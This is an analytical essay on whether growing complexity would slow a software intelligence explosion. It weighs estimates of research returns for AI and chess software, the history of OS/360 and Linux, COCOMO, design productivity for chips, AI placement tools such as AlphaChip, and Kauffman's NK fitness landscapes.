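In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, noted that the brains of human ancestors kept growing over millions of years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous, so natural selection could favour bigger brains only while the benefits of the extra tissue outweighed these drawbacks. Selection was not becoming a better designer during this time. Yudkowsky inferred that if such a process could keep producing gains, a designer that improved along with its designs should do much better.

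The last step is valid. If constant effort gives constant gains, then *p* is 1, and feeding the gains back into the effort makes growth exponential. The argument is weaker where it uses brain size as a stand-in for design ability. Brains may have grown largely by adding more of the same tissue, which needs little new design. Bigger brains may also have remained a net advantage because rivals' brains were growing too, or because language and tools gave people more uses for them. The argument is therefore better evidence that extra intelligence stayed useful than that it stayed easy to design.

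Thorstad responds that arguments of this kind don't meet the burden of proof. He is attacking the hypothesis that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks a claim that strong needs much better support than an analogy or two, especially when research productivity has fallen in so many fields. He is right about the hominid analogy. But Naam and Chollet also relied on analogies, and software research is a closer comparison than any of these.

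### Estimates from software research

The best measurements come from chess. Stockfish is a leading open-source chess program, and its developers measure how many Elo points each update adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have given the same gain, which avoids the problem with Felten's scale. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated *λ*/*β* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

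The ratio of 0.83 is slightly below the threshold of 1, but not far enough below to rule out a value above it. It would also be a mild brake. If *λ* is 1, a self-improving chess program with this ratio would become more efficient roughly as the fifth power of time, so doubling the time since the start would multiply its efficiency by about 32. Epoch AI reports estimates of 0.25 and 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, which imply a far stronger slowdown. Software has so far been much easier to keep improving than most things people work on.

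The institute also made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four central estimates were above 1, but none significantly. In each field the researchers had only one data point, an average rate of progress. They measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields. Some of the figures also measure how efficiently a program learns, but the equation requires a measure of how efficiently it runs.

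Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to make a forecast from this evidence. The research group starts with a ratio of 1.4 for computer vision and doubles it, because cheaper training also lets developers build more capable models. Improvements made after the main training raise it to 4. The group then lowers it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, the group lowers it to 1.2 to allow for returns that worsen as software matures.

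Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around that figure and a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over the research. Several of the adjustments are larger than the distance between the final estimate and 1, and most are judgements. The result also depends on how much progress relies on experiments. Forethought's central case gives thinking and computing equal weight, but if computing had two-thirds of the weight, the ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 and progress would slow down.

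Even a ratio of 1.2 would accelerate progress only gradually. With Forethought's central values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 97% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, when the software is a thousand times as efficient, a doubling still takes 71% as long as it did at the start. Forethought also assumes that progress slows as software nears its limits, which would weaken the acceleration further. Most of the speed in its forecast comes from a separate assumption that full automation would initially make software progress about eight times faster.

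These estimates show roughly how fast software improvements have become harder to find, and the chess figure makes a severe slowdown unlikely for that kind of program. But none of them includes a measure of complexity, so they cannot show how much of the difficulty came from having more to understand. They are also all subject to Ord's warning that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change beyond that range.

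### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI systems help their developers enough for progress to speed up without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, tripling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 7 points. For the feedback loop to continue, those 7 points must in turn triple the productivity of AI research, or raise it by about 15% per point.

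The actual gain per point seems to be below the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

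This is a rough calculation, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineering speeds up only part of AI research, so the true figure may be well below 9%. The survey also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, while the score they use comes from a different model.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate that it rises tenfold. If it does, and research effort grows as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already be above it. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would mean that each unit of it produces less and the threshold is higher. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in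 six months.

The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore not very informative. The trend may be more so, because Cunningham and colleagues think each point of capability now adds more to research than it used to. In a note for METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

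A stronger loop might still give only a short burst of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes a common complaint that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. If the complaint is right, productivity gains measured while easy improvements remain will make the loop look stronger than it is.

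Anthropic's own evidence is consistent with a weak loop. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This is evidence against a dramatic acceleration having already begun, but it doesn't show whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) tests for that with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones, but at first the effect may be too small to notice. A company can also double its pace while the number is below 1, just by buying more chips.

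## Why large software systems become costly to change

Records of large programs include a rough measure of complexity, which the estimates of research returns lack. Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded how many parts of a program its maintainers change for each new version, how fast the program grows and, in some cases, how many people work on it.

The earliest detailed records come from OS/360, the operating system IBM built for its System/360 computers in the 1960s. Fred Brooks, who managed the project, described it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). OS/360 was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate, and did not perform very well until several releases after the first. IBM kept extending it for years, until it had about 3.5 million statements of code.

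### How one change leads to others

Many programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so that 67 meant 1967. Other programs came to depend on this format. One might sort invoices by year, another might subtract a birth year to find a customer's age, and another might use 99 to mark a record with no date. As 2000 approached, companies had to find every program that made such an assumption, and few had a list of them. Rewriting a single date calculation was easy, but most of the work was finding and testing everything that depended on dates.

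Hidden assumptions like this accumulate because nobody can understand the whole of a large program. Belady and Lehman, in *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, call a program large when it serves too many purposes for one person to understand it. Several people then have to divide the work, agree on how their parts will fit together and write down what they agreed. They rarely write it down completely or correctly. What they leave out stays in the memories of whoever made the decisions, and a later programmer discovers it when a change breaks something.

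Repairs add to the problem because fixing a fault puts a program into a state that nobody has tried before, whereas replacing a worn bearing returns a machine to its original state. Maintenance teams are under pressure to work quickly and cheaply, so they seldom improve the program's structure and often make it messier. Belady and Lehman complain that companies also tend to give repairs to their newest programmers, because the people who know the system best have moved on to design or management. Brooks estimated that each fix has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another defect. At 50%, removing 100 defects takes about 200 fixes, because the first 100 fixes introduce about 50 new defects, fixing those introduces about 25 more, and so on.

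Adding people to a software project increases the time spent on coordination. Brooks pointed out that the number of pairs of people who may need to talk grows faster than the team. A team of 5 has 10 such pairs, and a team of 50 has 1,225. Newcomers also take up the time of the people who train them, and Brooks concluded that adding people to a late project makes it later. This is a form of the stepping-on-toes effect, but complexity contributes to it, since a programmer who understood the whole system would have less need to consult others.

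Better tools reduce only some of these costs. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides software work into the essential and the accidental. Essential work is deciding which concepts make up a program and how they fit together. For a payroll program, this includes working out how overtime affects tax and what happens when someone changes jobs mid-month. Accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and making them run within the limits of a computer's memory and speed.

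Most of the big gains in productivity had come from easing the accidental work, for example with better languages. Removing all of that work would still leave the essential work, so it would raise output tenfold only if accidental work took up nine-tenths of a programmer's time. Brooks doubted that it took up so much, and he expected no single development to raise productivity tenfold within a decade.

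The essential work also grows with the program. When programmers notice two identical parts, they usually replace them with one shared part, so a longer program tends to have more distinct parts rather than more copies of the same ones. In this respect, software resembles the brain as Allen and Greaves described it more than it resembles a memory chip.

### Measurements from OS/360

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, looked for these costs in IBM's records. OS/360 consisted of modules, pieces of code that each did a particular job. For each of about twenty releases, they compared the number of modules in the system with the number that programmers had handled, or worked on, in preparing it. If *R* is the release number, the share of modules handled roughly followed this curve:

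share handled = 0.14 + 0.0012*R*²

The system itself grew by about 200 modules with each release. Combining the two fitted trends gives the amount of work behind each module of growth, which the paper does not calculate:

| Release | Modules in the system | Share handled | Modules handled | Handled per module of net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,760 | 17% | 300 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2,760 | 26% | 720 | 3.6 |
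| 15 | 3,760 | 41% | 1,540 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 4,760 | 62% | 2,950 | 14.8 |

By release 20, programmers were handling about ten times as many modules for the same net growth as they had at release 5. IBM changed its methods, tools and staffing, but the programmers still handled about eleven modules a day. At that rate, the work for release 5 takes about four weeks and the work for release 20 about nine months. Belady and Lehman also found steady rates of work, at different levels, in four other systems.

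Attempts to expand IBM's OS/360 faster caused trouble. Three releases each added more than about 400 modules. One needed an unplanned clean-up release afterwards, and the other two came out late and performed disappointingly. After the last of the three, release 20, IBM split the system into at least two.

The measure behind these figures has faults, which weakens them as evidence for the complexity brake. Belady and Lehman call it "clearly inadequate", because the share of modules handled depends on what managers ask for as well as on how tangled the program is. Support for a new kind of disk drive, for example, might require changes throughout even a tidy program. Work on existing modules can also improve a program without making it larger. The mechanism itself has some support, because people who worked on the system confirmed that maintenance teams tended to remove the symptoms of a fault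 and leave its cause.

### Lehman's laws and the burden of upkeep

Lehman turned observations like these into a set of laws, eventually eight. The law of increasing complexity says that a program in continual change becomes more complex, and harder to change, unless people work specifically to prevent this. He treated declining growth as a consequence of this law rather than as a separate law. When resources are limited, Lehman (1996) argues, growth slows whether maintainers ignore complexity, which makes each addition harder, or work to control it, which leaves less effort for additions.

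Belady and Lehman had already written down a model in which growth stops altogether. Suppose a team has *h* hours a week to look after a program with *m* modules. Adding a module takes *e* hours and repairing an error takes *c* hours. Each hour of work introduces *f* errors, and each existing module produces another *d* errors a week. The team's hours then divide into repairs and growth:

*h* = *c*(*fh* + *dm*) + *e* × d*m*/d*t*

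Growth stops when repairs take up all the hours, which happens at this size:

*m* = *h*(1 − *cf*)/(*cd*)

For example, a team with 1,000 hours a week might spend a fifth of them fixing errors its own work introduces, and 0.1 hours a week repairing each existing module. It can maintain at most 1,000 × 0.8/0.1 = 8,000 modules. Doubling the team doubles the limit. If managers later cut the team, the program may already be too large for the remaining programmers to maintain, and errors accumulate.

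In this example, each module needs six minutes of repairs whether the program has 100 modules or 8,000. Growth stops only because there are more modules to maintain. No part of the program has become harder to understand. Slowing growth is therefore weak evidence for the complexity brake unless the upkeep of each module also rises.

A rough check using the OS/360 figures assumes that 200 of the modules handled for each release were new, that the rest were upkeep, and that programmers handled eleven modules a day throughout. On these assumptions, they worked on each existing module about once every 480 days at release 5, 350 days at release 10, 390 days at release 15 and 460 days at release 20. Upkeep per module therefore shows no clear upward trend. A system that simply had more code to maintain would have slowed down in much the same way.

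This check could miss some of the later work, because the records count a module once per release however often programmers changed it, and a long release leaves more time for repeated changes. The records also don't show whether each change took more thought. But the tenfold rise in work per added module, which looks like the best evidence for the brake in software, can be explained without it.

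### The cost of building a larger program

Formulas for estimating the cost of new software also include a penalty for size. The best known is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. It estimates effort in person-months, each a month's work by one person, from the length of the program in thousands of lines of code (KLOC):

effort = *a* × KLOC^*b*

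The constants depend on the kind of project. In lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, *Function Point Estimation and COCOMO*, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.05 for small, stable projects with little innovation. For "embedded" projects, which have to work within tight constraints from hardware or regulations, *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 1.2. The embedded constants give these costs:

- 10 KLOC: 3.6 × 10^1.2 ≈ 57 person-months, or 5.7 per thousand lines.
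- 1,000 KLOC: 3.6 × 1,000^1.2 ≈ 14,300 person-months, or 14.3 per thousand lines.

If cost grows as a program's length to the power of 1.2, a program a hundred times as long costs about 250 times as much, or about two and a half times as much per line. With an exponent of 1.05, each line would cost only about a quarter more.

Even the larger exponent implies only a mild slowdown. If the formula described one program growing under a team of fixed size, the program's length would rise as time to the power of 0.83. When the project was ten times as old, the team would still be adding lines at about two-thirds of its earlier rate. According to the fitted trends, OS/360's growth per day fell about tenfold between releases 5 and 20. Maintenance may explain much of the difference, because COCOMO's basic formula covers only initial development. Belady and Lehman cite estimates that 50 to 90% of a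 large system's lifetime cost comes after its first release.

Boehm fitted his formula to different projects, and long programs may differ from short ones in more than length. Belady and Lehman reproduce Bell Labs figures that show how large such differences can be. Programmers on two control programs of about 50,000 words each produced 515 and 630 words a year. Those on a compiler and another translation program, which were somewhat shorter and had much better-defined jobs, produced more than 2,200. The control programs had many more kinds of function to coordinate, but they also had 60 and 83 programmers, compared with 9 and 13 for the other two programs. Nobody knew how much of the gap came from complexity and how much from the number of people.

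The exponent also depends on how people organize the work. The USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) updated the model as COCOMO II, in which *b* varies with five features of a project, including how well the team works together and how thoroughly it settles the design early. The exponent ranges from about 1.23 in the worst case to 0.91 in the best, at which a larger program would cost less per line than a smaller one.

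### The growth of Linux

Linus Torvalds began writing the Linux operating system in 1991. Unlike OS/360, which belonged to one company, Linux is open source, so anyone may read the code and propose changes. In *Evolution in Open Source Software*, Godfrey and Tu (2000) examined 96 versions of its kernel, the central part that manages memory and hardware. They expected growth to slow as the kernel got larger, especially because its developers worked with little central planning.

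Instead, it sped up. If *X* is the number of days since version 1.0 came out in March 1994, and *Y* is the number of lines without comments and blanks, then the development versions closely followed this curve:

*Y* = 0.21*X*² + 252*X* + 90,055

The slope of the curve is 0.42*X* + 252 lines a day, where *X* is the number of days since March 1994. The kernel grew by about 250 lines a day at first and by more than 1,100 a day by January 2000, but daily growth as a share of its size fell from 0.28% to 0.07%.

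The type of code explains much of this. More than 60% of the kernel was drivers, the code that lets it operate particular devices such as network cards. A driver can be long and complicated, but it depends little on other drivers, so someone who writes one for a new card doesn't need to understand the drivers for older cards. The kernel's core was small, and a working copy of Linux used only 15 to 50% of the source files. The number of lines therefore rose much faster than the amount any one programmer had to understand, which is what modularity is meant to achieve.

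The Linux kernel has kept growing. It had about 2.2 million lines in January 2000, counting comments and blanks. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) gives a total of 40,063,856 for early 2025, including documentation. That was twice its size in mid-2015, and Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, saw no sign of a slowdown. By July 2026 the total had passed 43 million, according to Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Much of this is not ordinary program code. In *Lines by C vs Rust* (2026), daroc, an editor at the news site LWN, counted 19.2 million lines of C, the kernel's main language, in a version from February 2026.

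These totals imply that the kernel gained a little over a million lines a year on average between 2000 and mid-2015, and about two million a year since. Growth has not slowed, but it has been close to steady over the past decade.

Many more people now contribute to each Linux kernel release. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* reports 389 developers for version 2.6.11 (2005) and 1,150 for version 2.6.30 (2009). *Development statistics for the 6.10 kernel* (Corbet, 2024) counted 1,918, and *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) counted a record 2,362. Since 2005, the number of contributors to a release has risen sixfold, while the number of lines added each year has roughly doubled.

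This suggests that output per person has fallen, but the number of contributors is a poor measure of effort. Some work on the kernel full time and others send in one small fix. Of the 2,141 developers who contributed to the version before 7.0, 333 were first-time contributors, according to Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026). Fixes also improve the kernel without making it much longer, and AI tools now find many of the bugs that people fix, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). Without a record of hours worked, nobody can say how much more work a typical change takes than it did in 2005.

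### Which of the laws held

Linux grew unusually fast in its early years. Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) studied a large set of open-source programs and found that faster-than-linear growth was rare, although many of the programs kept growing linearly. Even linear growth conflicts with the idea that growth declines, unless more people were needed to sustain it.

Tests of the full set of laws have had mixed results. Neamtiu and colleagues (2013) studied nine open-source programs over long periods and found that only two laws held in all of them. These laws state that people keep changing the programs they use and that those programs keep growing, and neither implies a brake. Herraiz and colleagues (2013) systematically reviewed the literature in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* and found that researchers still disagreed about whether several of the laws were valid.

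The law of increasing complexity is especially hard to test. Under the law, complexity can fall if people work to reduce it, so a program that gets simpler refutes the law only if someone can show that nobody did such work. Results also depend on what researchers measure. In the Linux kernel, the average function (a short block of code with one job) became simpler over the years, mainly because developers kept adding small functions. But this also meant that the kernel as a whole had more functions that might interact.

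The evidence from software shows more clearly that larger programs take more effort per line than that development generally slows down. In the COCOMO model, each line takes up to two and a half times as much effort when a program is a hundred times as long, partly because of coordination. Linux suggests that a project can keep growing despite this if enough people join it. OS/360 suggests that adding people doesn't always work, because changes in staffing made no visible difference to the number of modules that programmers handled each day. Linux probably had an advantage because so much of its new code was in drivers that people could write separately.

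However, a program does not necessarily improve as fast as it grows. A driver for a new graphics card may add thousands of lines to Linux, but it does nothing for someone who owns a different card.

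## How chip design kept pace with growing transistor counts

Chips have grown faster than programs. A chip is a piece of silicon covered in transistors, tiny switches that engineers wire together to do arithmetic and store data. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and by 1995 a chip could have up to 20 million. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes a plot of a patch of a chip about a quarter of a millimetre on each side, with every layer of wiring in its own colour. Plotting the whole chip at that scale would have taken 6,400 pages.

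### The productivity gap

In the late 1990s the industry expected its designers to fall behind. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) reported that the number of transistors on a leading chip was growing by 58% a year, while the productivity of processor designers had grown by 21% a year. At those rates, transistor counts multiply by about 97 in ten years and each engineer's output by about 6.7. The number of engineers needed for one chip therefore rises about 14-fold:

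(1.58/1.21)^10 ≈ 14.4

Hiring could not close such a gap for long. The association found that design teams became inefficient above 250 to 300 people, much as Brooks had found with programmers. A team of 100 that grew by 30% a year would pass 300 in just over four years. The association's design experts agreed that a crisis was approaching.

The crisis never came, according to *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013). Harry Foster, who studies how companies check their chips, puts annual growth at about 40% for transistor counts and 20% for design productivity, which compounds to less than a fivefold gap in ten years. The 1997 roadmap's own forecast for microprocessors, from 11 million transistors in 1997 to 1.4 billion in 2012, also implies growth of 38% a year rather than 58%. Intel's Ivy Bridge processors of 2012 had about 1.4 billion transistors, so the industry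 did build the chips it had forecast, but the gap it had to close was probably much smaller than 14-fold.

A productivity gap also differs somewhat from a complexity brake. If an engineer's output rises by 21% a year, each transistor takes less work every year, but the brake is about the work needed for similar gains in what customers value, such as performance. The *Design* chapter (2001) of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which replaced the American roadmap, mentions an industry saying that a product's value rises only linearly while its transistor count rises exponentially. It also cites Pollack's rule, under which doubling the transistors in a processor core raises its performance by only about 40%. If these rules of thumb are right, each similar gain took more transistors than the last, and designers had to get faster just to keep the work per gain steady.

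### What designers no longer had to know

Suppose an engineer wants a chip that counts the cars in a car park and lights a "full" sign at 200. In the early 1970s she would have drawn its transistors by hand. She would have needed to know how wide to make each one, how much current it could supply and how close together two wires could run.

Standard cells removed most of that work. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as one that outputs a 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Specialists design a library of cells for each manufacturing process and record how much space, time and power each cell takes. The engineer can then build her counter without knowing how the transistors inside a cell work.

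The designer still had to choose the cells and connect them. With a hardware description language, she can write that the count goes up by one when a car enters, and a synthesis program finds a set of cells that behaves this way, so she no longer has to know which cells her chip contains. If she asks for a faster circuit, the program finds a different set.

Placement and routing programs also position the cells on the chip and wire them together. No program can try every arrangement, since even 20 cells can be placed in 20 positions in more than two quintillion ways. Instead, a program can make a change and keep it if the wires get shorter or less crowded. Engineers no longer have to know where each cell is, and nobody has to understand why one arrangement is better than another, so premise 3, that improving a system requires understanding it, is false for this step.

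By the late 1990s, engineers could reuse whole blocks of circuitry, such as a processor licensed from the British company Arm. They needed to know which signals went in and out of a block, but not how it worked. Engineers also reuse their own blocks. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, and its full design includes 144 copies of one processing unit. Later copies take much less design work than the first. A chip's transistor count can therefore grow much faster than the length of its design's shortest description, as it does in memory chips.

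These simplifications sometimes failed. Synthesis programs could estimate a circuit's speed from its cells alone as long as signals crossed the wires almost instantly. As transistors shrank, they switched faster, but the wires between them did not speed up to match. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected wires to cause most of the delay as the smallest features approached 100 nanometres. Synthesis programs then couldn't estimate a circuit's speed without the locations of its cells, so toolmakers combined synthesis with placement. Chip designers could still ignore much of the physics, but only because toolmakers had learned more of it. Many chip companies could share the cost of that learning.

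### What the tools saved

The ITRS includes estimates by the research firm Gartner Dataquest of how many logic gates a designer could complete in a year. A gate is a small circuit, counted here as four transistors. The estimates start in 1990, when design with hardware description languages began to spread.

| Year | Change | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
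| 1993 | Automatic placement and routing | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who follow a design from logic to layout | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Synthesis and layout tools combined | 91,000 |

Designers' productivity rose about 23-fold in eleven years, or 33% a year, well above the 21% that had caused the alarm and not far below the growth in microprocessor transistor counts. The two kinds of reuse together raised output sixfold, and the other three changes together raised it less than fourfold. Reuse presumably looks so effective because the count includes gates that someone had already designed. The 1995 improvement is an exception to the general pattern because it came from engineers who understood more of the process rather than less.

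The ITRS applied these figures to a chip for a handheld organizer with 3 million gates. Designing it in 2001 cost about $15 million and took about 33 designer-years. At 1990 productivity, it would have cost $342 million and taken 750 designer-years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* reports a later version of the estimate, presented by chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng in 2013. A portable consumer chip cost about $40 million to design in 2011 and would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances made since 1993.

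Without the tools, companies would have made simpler chips rather than pay $7.7 billion to design one for a phone, so the difference isn't money they saved. The productivity figures are also uncertain. A Japanese industry group estimated that designers in 1999 completed about six times as many new gates a year as Dataquest estimated. But both estimates are far above the 1990 level, and the finished chips are further evidence that output per designer rose a great deal.

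### What the tools did not remove

Synthesis gives the engineer a circuit that does what she wrote, which may not be what she meant. If she forgot that one car can enter at the moment another leaves, the finished chip will miscount. Engineers look for such mistakes before manufacture, mostly by simulating the chip, and call this verification. They cannot check everything, because a circuit that stores just 300 bits has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. A few entries were missing from a table inside the processor, and the mistake cost Intel $475 million.

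By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers, according to the ITRS. Verification now takes about half of project time, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. Most of the respondents' projects were behind schedule.

The survey also measures the share of chips whose first manufactured version was good enough to sell. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that this share was historically about 30%, then fell to 24% and, in the 2024 survey, to 14%. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a further drop to 5% in 2026.

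Part of the earlier fall may be due to a change in who answered the survey. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the company began recruiting participants differently in 2024, so the figures since then compare well with each other but less well with earlier ones. The latest fall doesn't have this problem, but the survey had only 320 participants working on chips of this kind, and 5% of them is 16 people. A first version may also fail partly because the company chose to manufacture early and fix mistakes in a second version.

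Even so, the complexity brake fits chip design best in verification. For most of the past twenty years, the success rate stayed fairly stable while chips grew, which suggests that verification was keeping up. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that this may have ended because the hardest failures now arise between parts that work correctly on their own, such as the software and the circuits that save power. Designers who reuse a block don't have to learn how it works inside, but they still need to know how it will behave alongside everything else. Siemens EDA does not claim to have identified a cause, and the chips in the survey have changed in several ways at once.

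Design has also become expensive on the newest manufacturing processes. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that designing an advanced chip costs about $50 million on the 28-nanometre process, which arrived around 2011, and about $540 million on the 5-nanometre process of 2020. The newer process fits roughly ten times as many transistors into the same area, so the design cost per available transistor barely changed. Between 1990 and 2001, by contrast, the design cost per gate fell from about $70 to about $5, judging by the ITRS figures.

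The high estimates of design cost describe large new designs and include the software that runs on them, so they are not clear evidence that chip design has stopped keeping pace. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Average Design Cost for Advanced Performance Multicore SoCs to Reach $12.2M* forecasts a much lower average of $12.2 million in 2027 for advanced chips with several processors. It also reports that software has cost significantly more than the silicon design on every process since 28 nanometres, so some of the rising cost of chips comes from programming.

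### The research behind Moore's law

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. Because transistor counts kept doubling at this pace, each researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

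While research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or just over four doublings, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold, or about 21.5 doublings. This puts the ratio *λ*/*β* in Jones's growth equation at about 5, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. By this measure, chips have been far easier to keep improving than chess software.

The comparison favors chips because it uses the number of transistors rather than their value. If value rises much more slowly, a ratio based on value would be much lower. A ratio above 1 also did not make growth accelerate, because extra transistors did not supply extra engineers.

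The 18-fold figure also doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from complexity, because much of the research went into the physics, chemistry and machinery of manufacturing. TechInsights' *Cost Explorer* (2025) puts the cost of developing one leading manufacturing process at close to $10 billion, many times even high estimates of the cost of designing a chip. Transistors get harder to shrink as their parts approach the size of atoms, however well engineers understand the chip's design.

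### AI in chip design

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could place macros, large blocks such as memories that engineers often positioned by hand over weeks or months. Their neural network placed the macros one at a time on a grid. Another program then filled in the standard cells, and the network received a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. After training on other chip blocks, the network produced layouts in under six hours that the team judged at least as good as those of human engineers. Google used the method on its own AI chips and later named it AlphaChip.

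Other researchers had trouble confirming the result, partly because Google had not released all its data and code. Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing pieces and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, often did better than Google's. Simulated annealing makes random changes and keeps the good ones, but accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not first trained Google's method on other blocks, had used far less computing power and had tested the method on outdated manufacturing processes. *Nature* reviewed the original paper again and let it stand with an addendum.

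In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, since revised, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) address some of these complaints. They test the AlphaChip release and Google's published guidance on pre-training, add designs for processes below 10 nanometres, and strengthen the simulated annealing they use for comparison. In their view, nobody has yet confirmed that Google's method scales to larger designs or that its pre-training works as Google described.

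The dispute over whether simulated annealing or a trained network is better at placement matters a great deal to toolmakers but has little bearing on the complexity brake. Both methods improve placement through trial and scoring, and neither requires anyone to understand the layout.

More recent results go beyond placement. At the end of 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton published radio-frequency circuits laid out by a deep-learning system. The shapes look almost random and make little sense to human designers, but several of the circuits performed very well when the team built and measured them. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google chip. In both cases, engineers could measure or check the result without knowing how the system reached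 it.

A whole processor is much harder to check than one small circuit, so verification could become the bottleneck if AI sped up the rest of chip design. Companies are therefore trying AI on verification as well. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants use it there beyond trials, but only 9% describe it as broadly integrated. They use it mainly to write tests, find what the tests have missed and trace the causes of failures. Tracing causes directly tests whether AI can make a complex chip easier to understand. Participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging, but these are impressions, not measurements of time saved.

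## How complexity limits and permits biological evolution

Natural selection improves organisms much as a placement program improves a chip layout. Mutations change genes at random, and a change spreads through the population if it helps organisms leave more offspring. Nobody has to understand the organism, so premise 3 of the complexity brake, that improving a system requires understanding it, is false here. But biologists have found reasons to expect complexity to slow evolution. If they are right, trial and error also becomes less effective as systems grow more complex.

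Biologists often picture the problem as a landscape. Each location is a possible set of genes, or genotype, and its height is that genotype's fitness, roughly how many offspring an organism with those genes leaves. Selection moves a population uphill. According to *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023), the geneticist Sewall Wright was already worried about rugged landscapes when he introduced the idea in 1932. He thought selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak but leave it there, below innumerable higher ones.

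### Kauffman's NK model

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model in the 1980s to study how interactions between genes make a fitness landscape rugged. An organism in the model has *N* genes, each in one of two versions. A gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on the versions of *K* other genes. The versions of those *K* + 1 genes can combine in 2^(*K* + 1) ways, and the model assigns each combination a random contribution between 0 and 1. The organism's fitness is the average of its *N* genes' contributions.

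If *K* is 0, which version of a gene is better doesn't depend on the other genes, so a population can improve one gene at a time, and there is only one peak. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two-thirds, so the peak has a fitness of about 0.67 however many genes there are.

If *K* is *N* − 1, every gene depends on every other. A single mutation then gives all the genes new random contributions, and the mutant's fitness has no relation to its parent's. A genotype has *N* neighbours that differ from it by one gene, and it is a peak if it is the fittest of these *N* + 1 genotypes. The chance of that is 1/(*N* + 1). Since there are 2^*N* genotypes, the expected number of peaks is:

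2^*N*/(*N* + 1)

This gives about 93 peaks for 10 genes and about 50,000 for 20.

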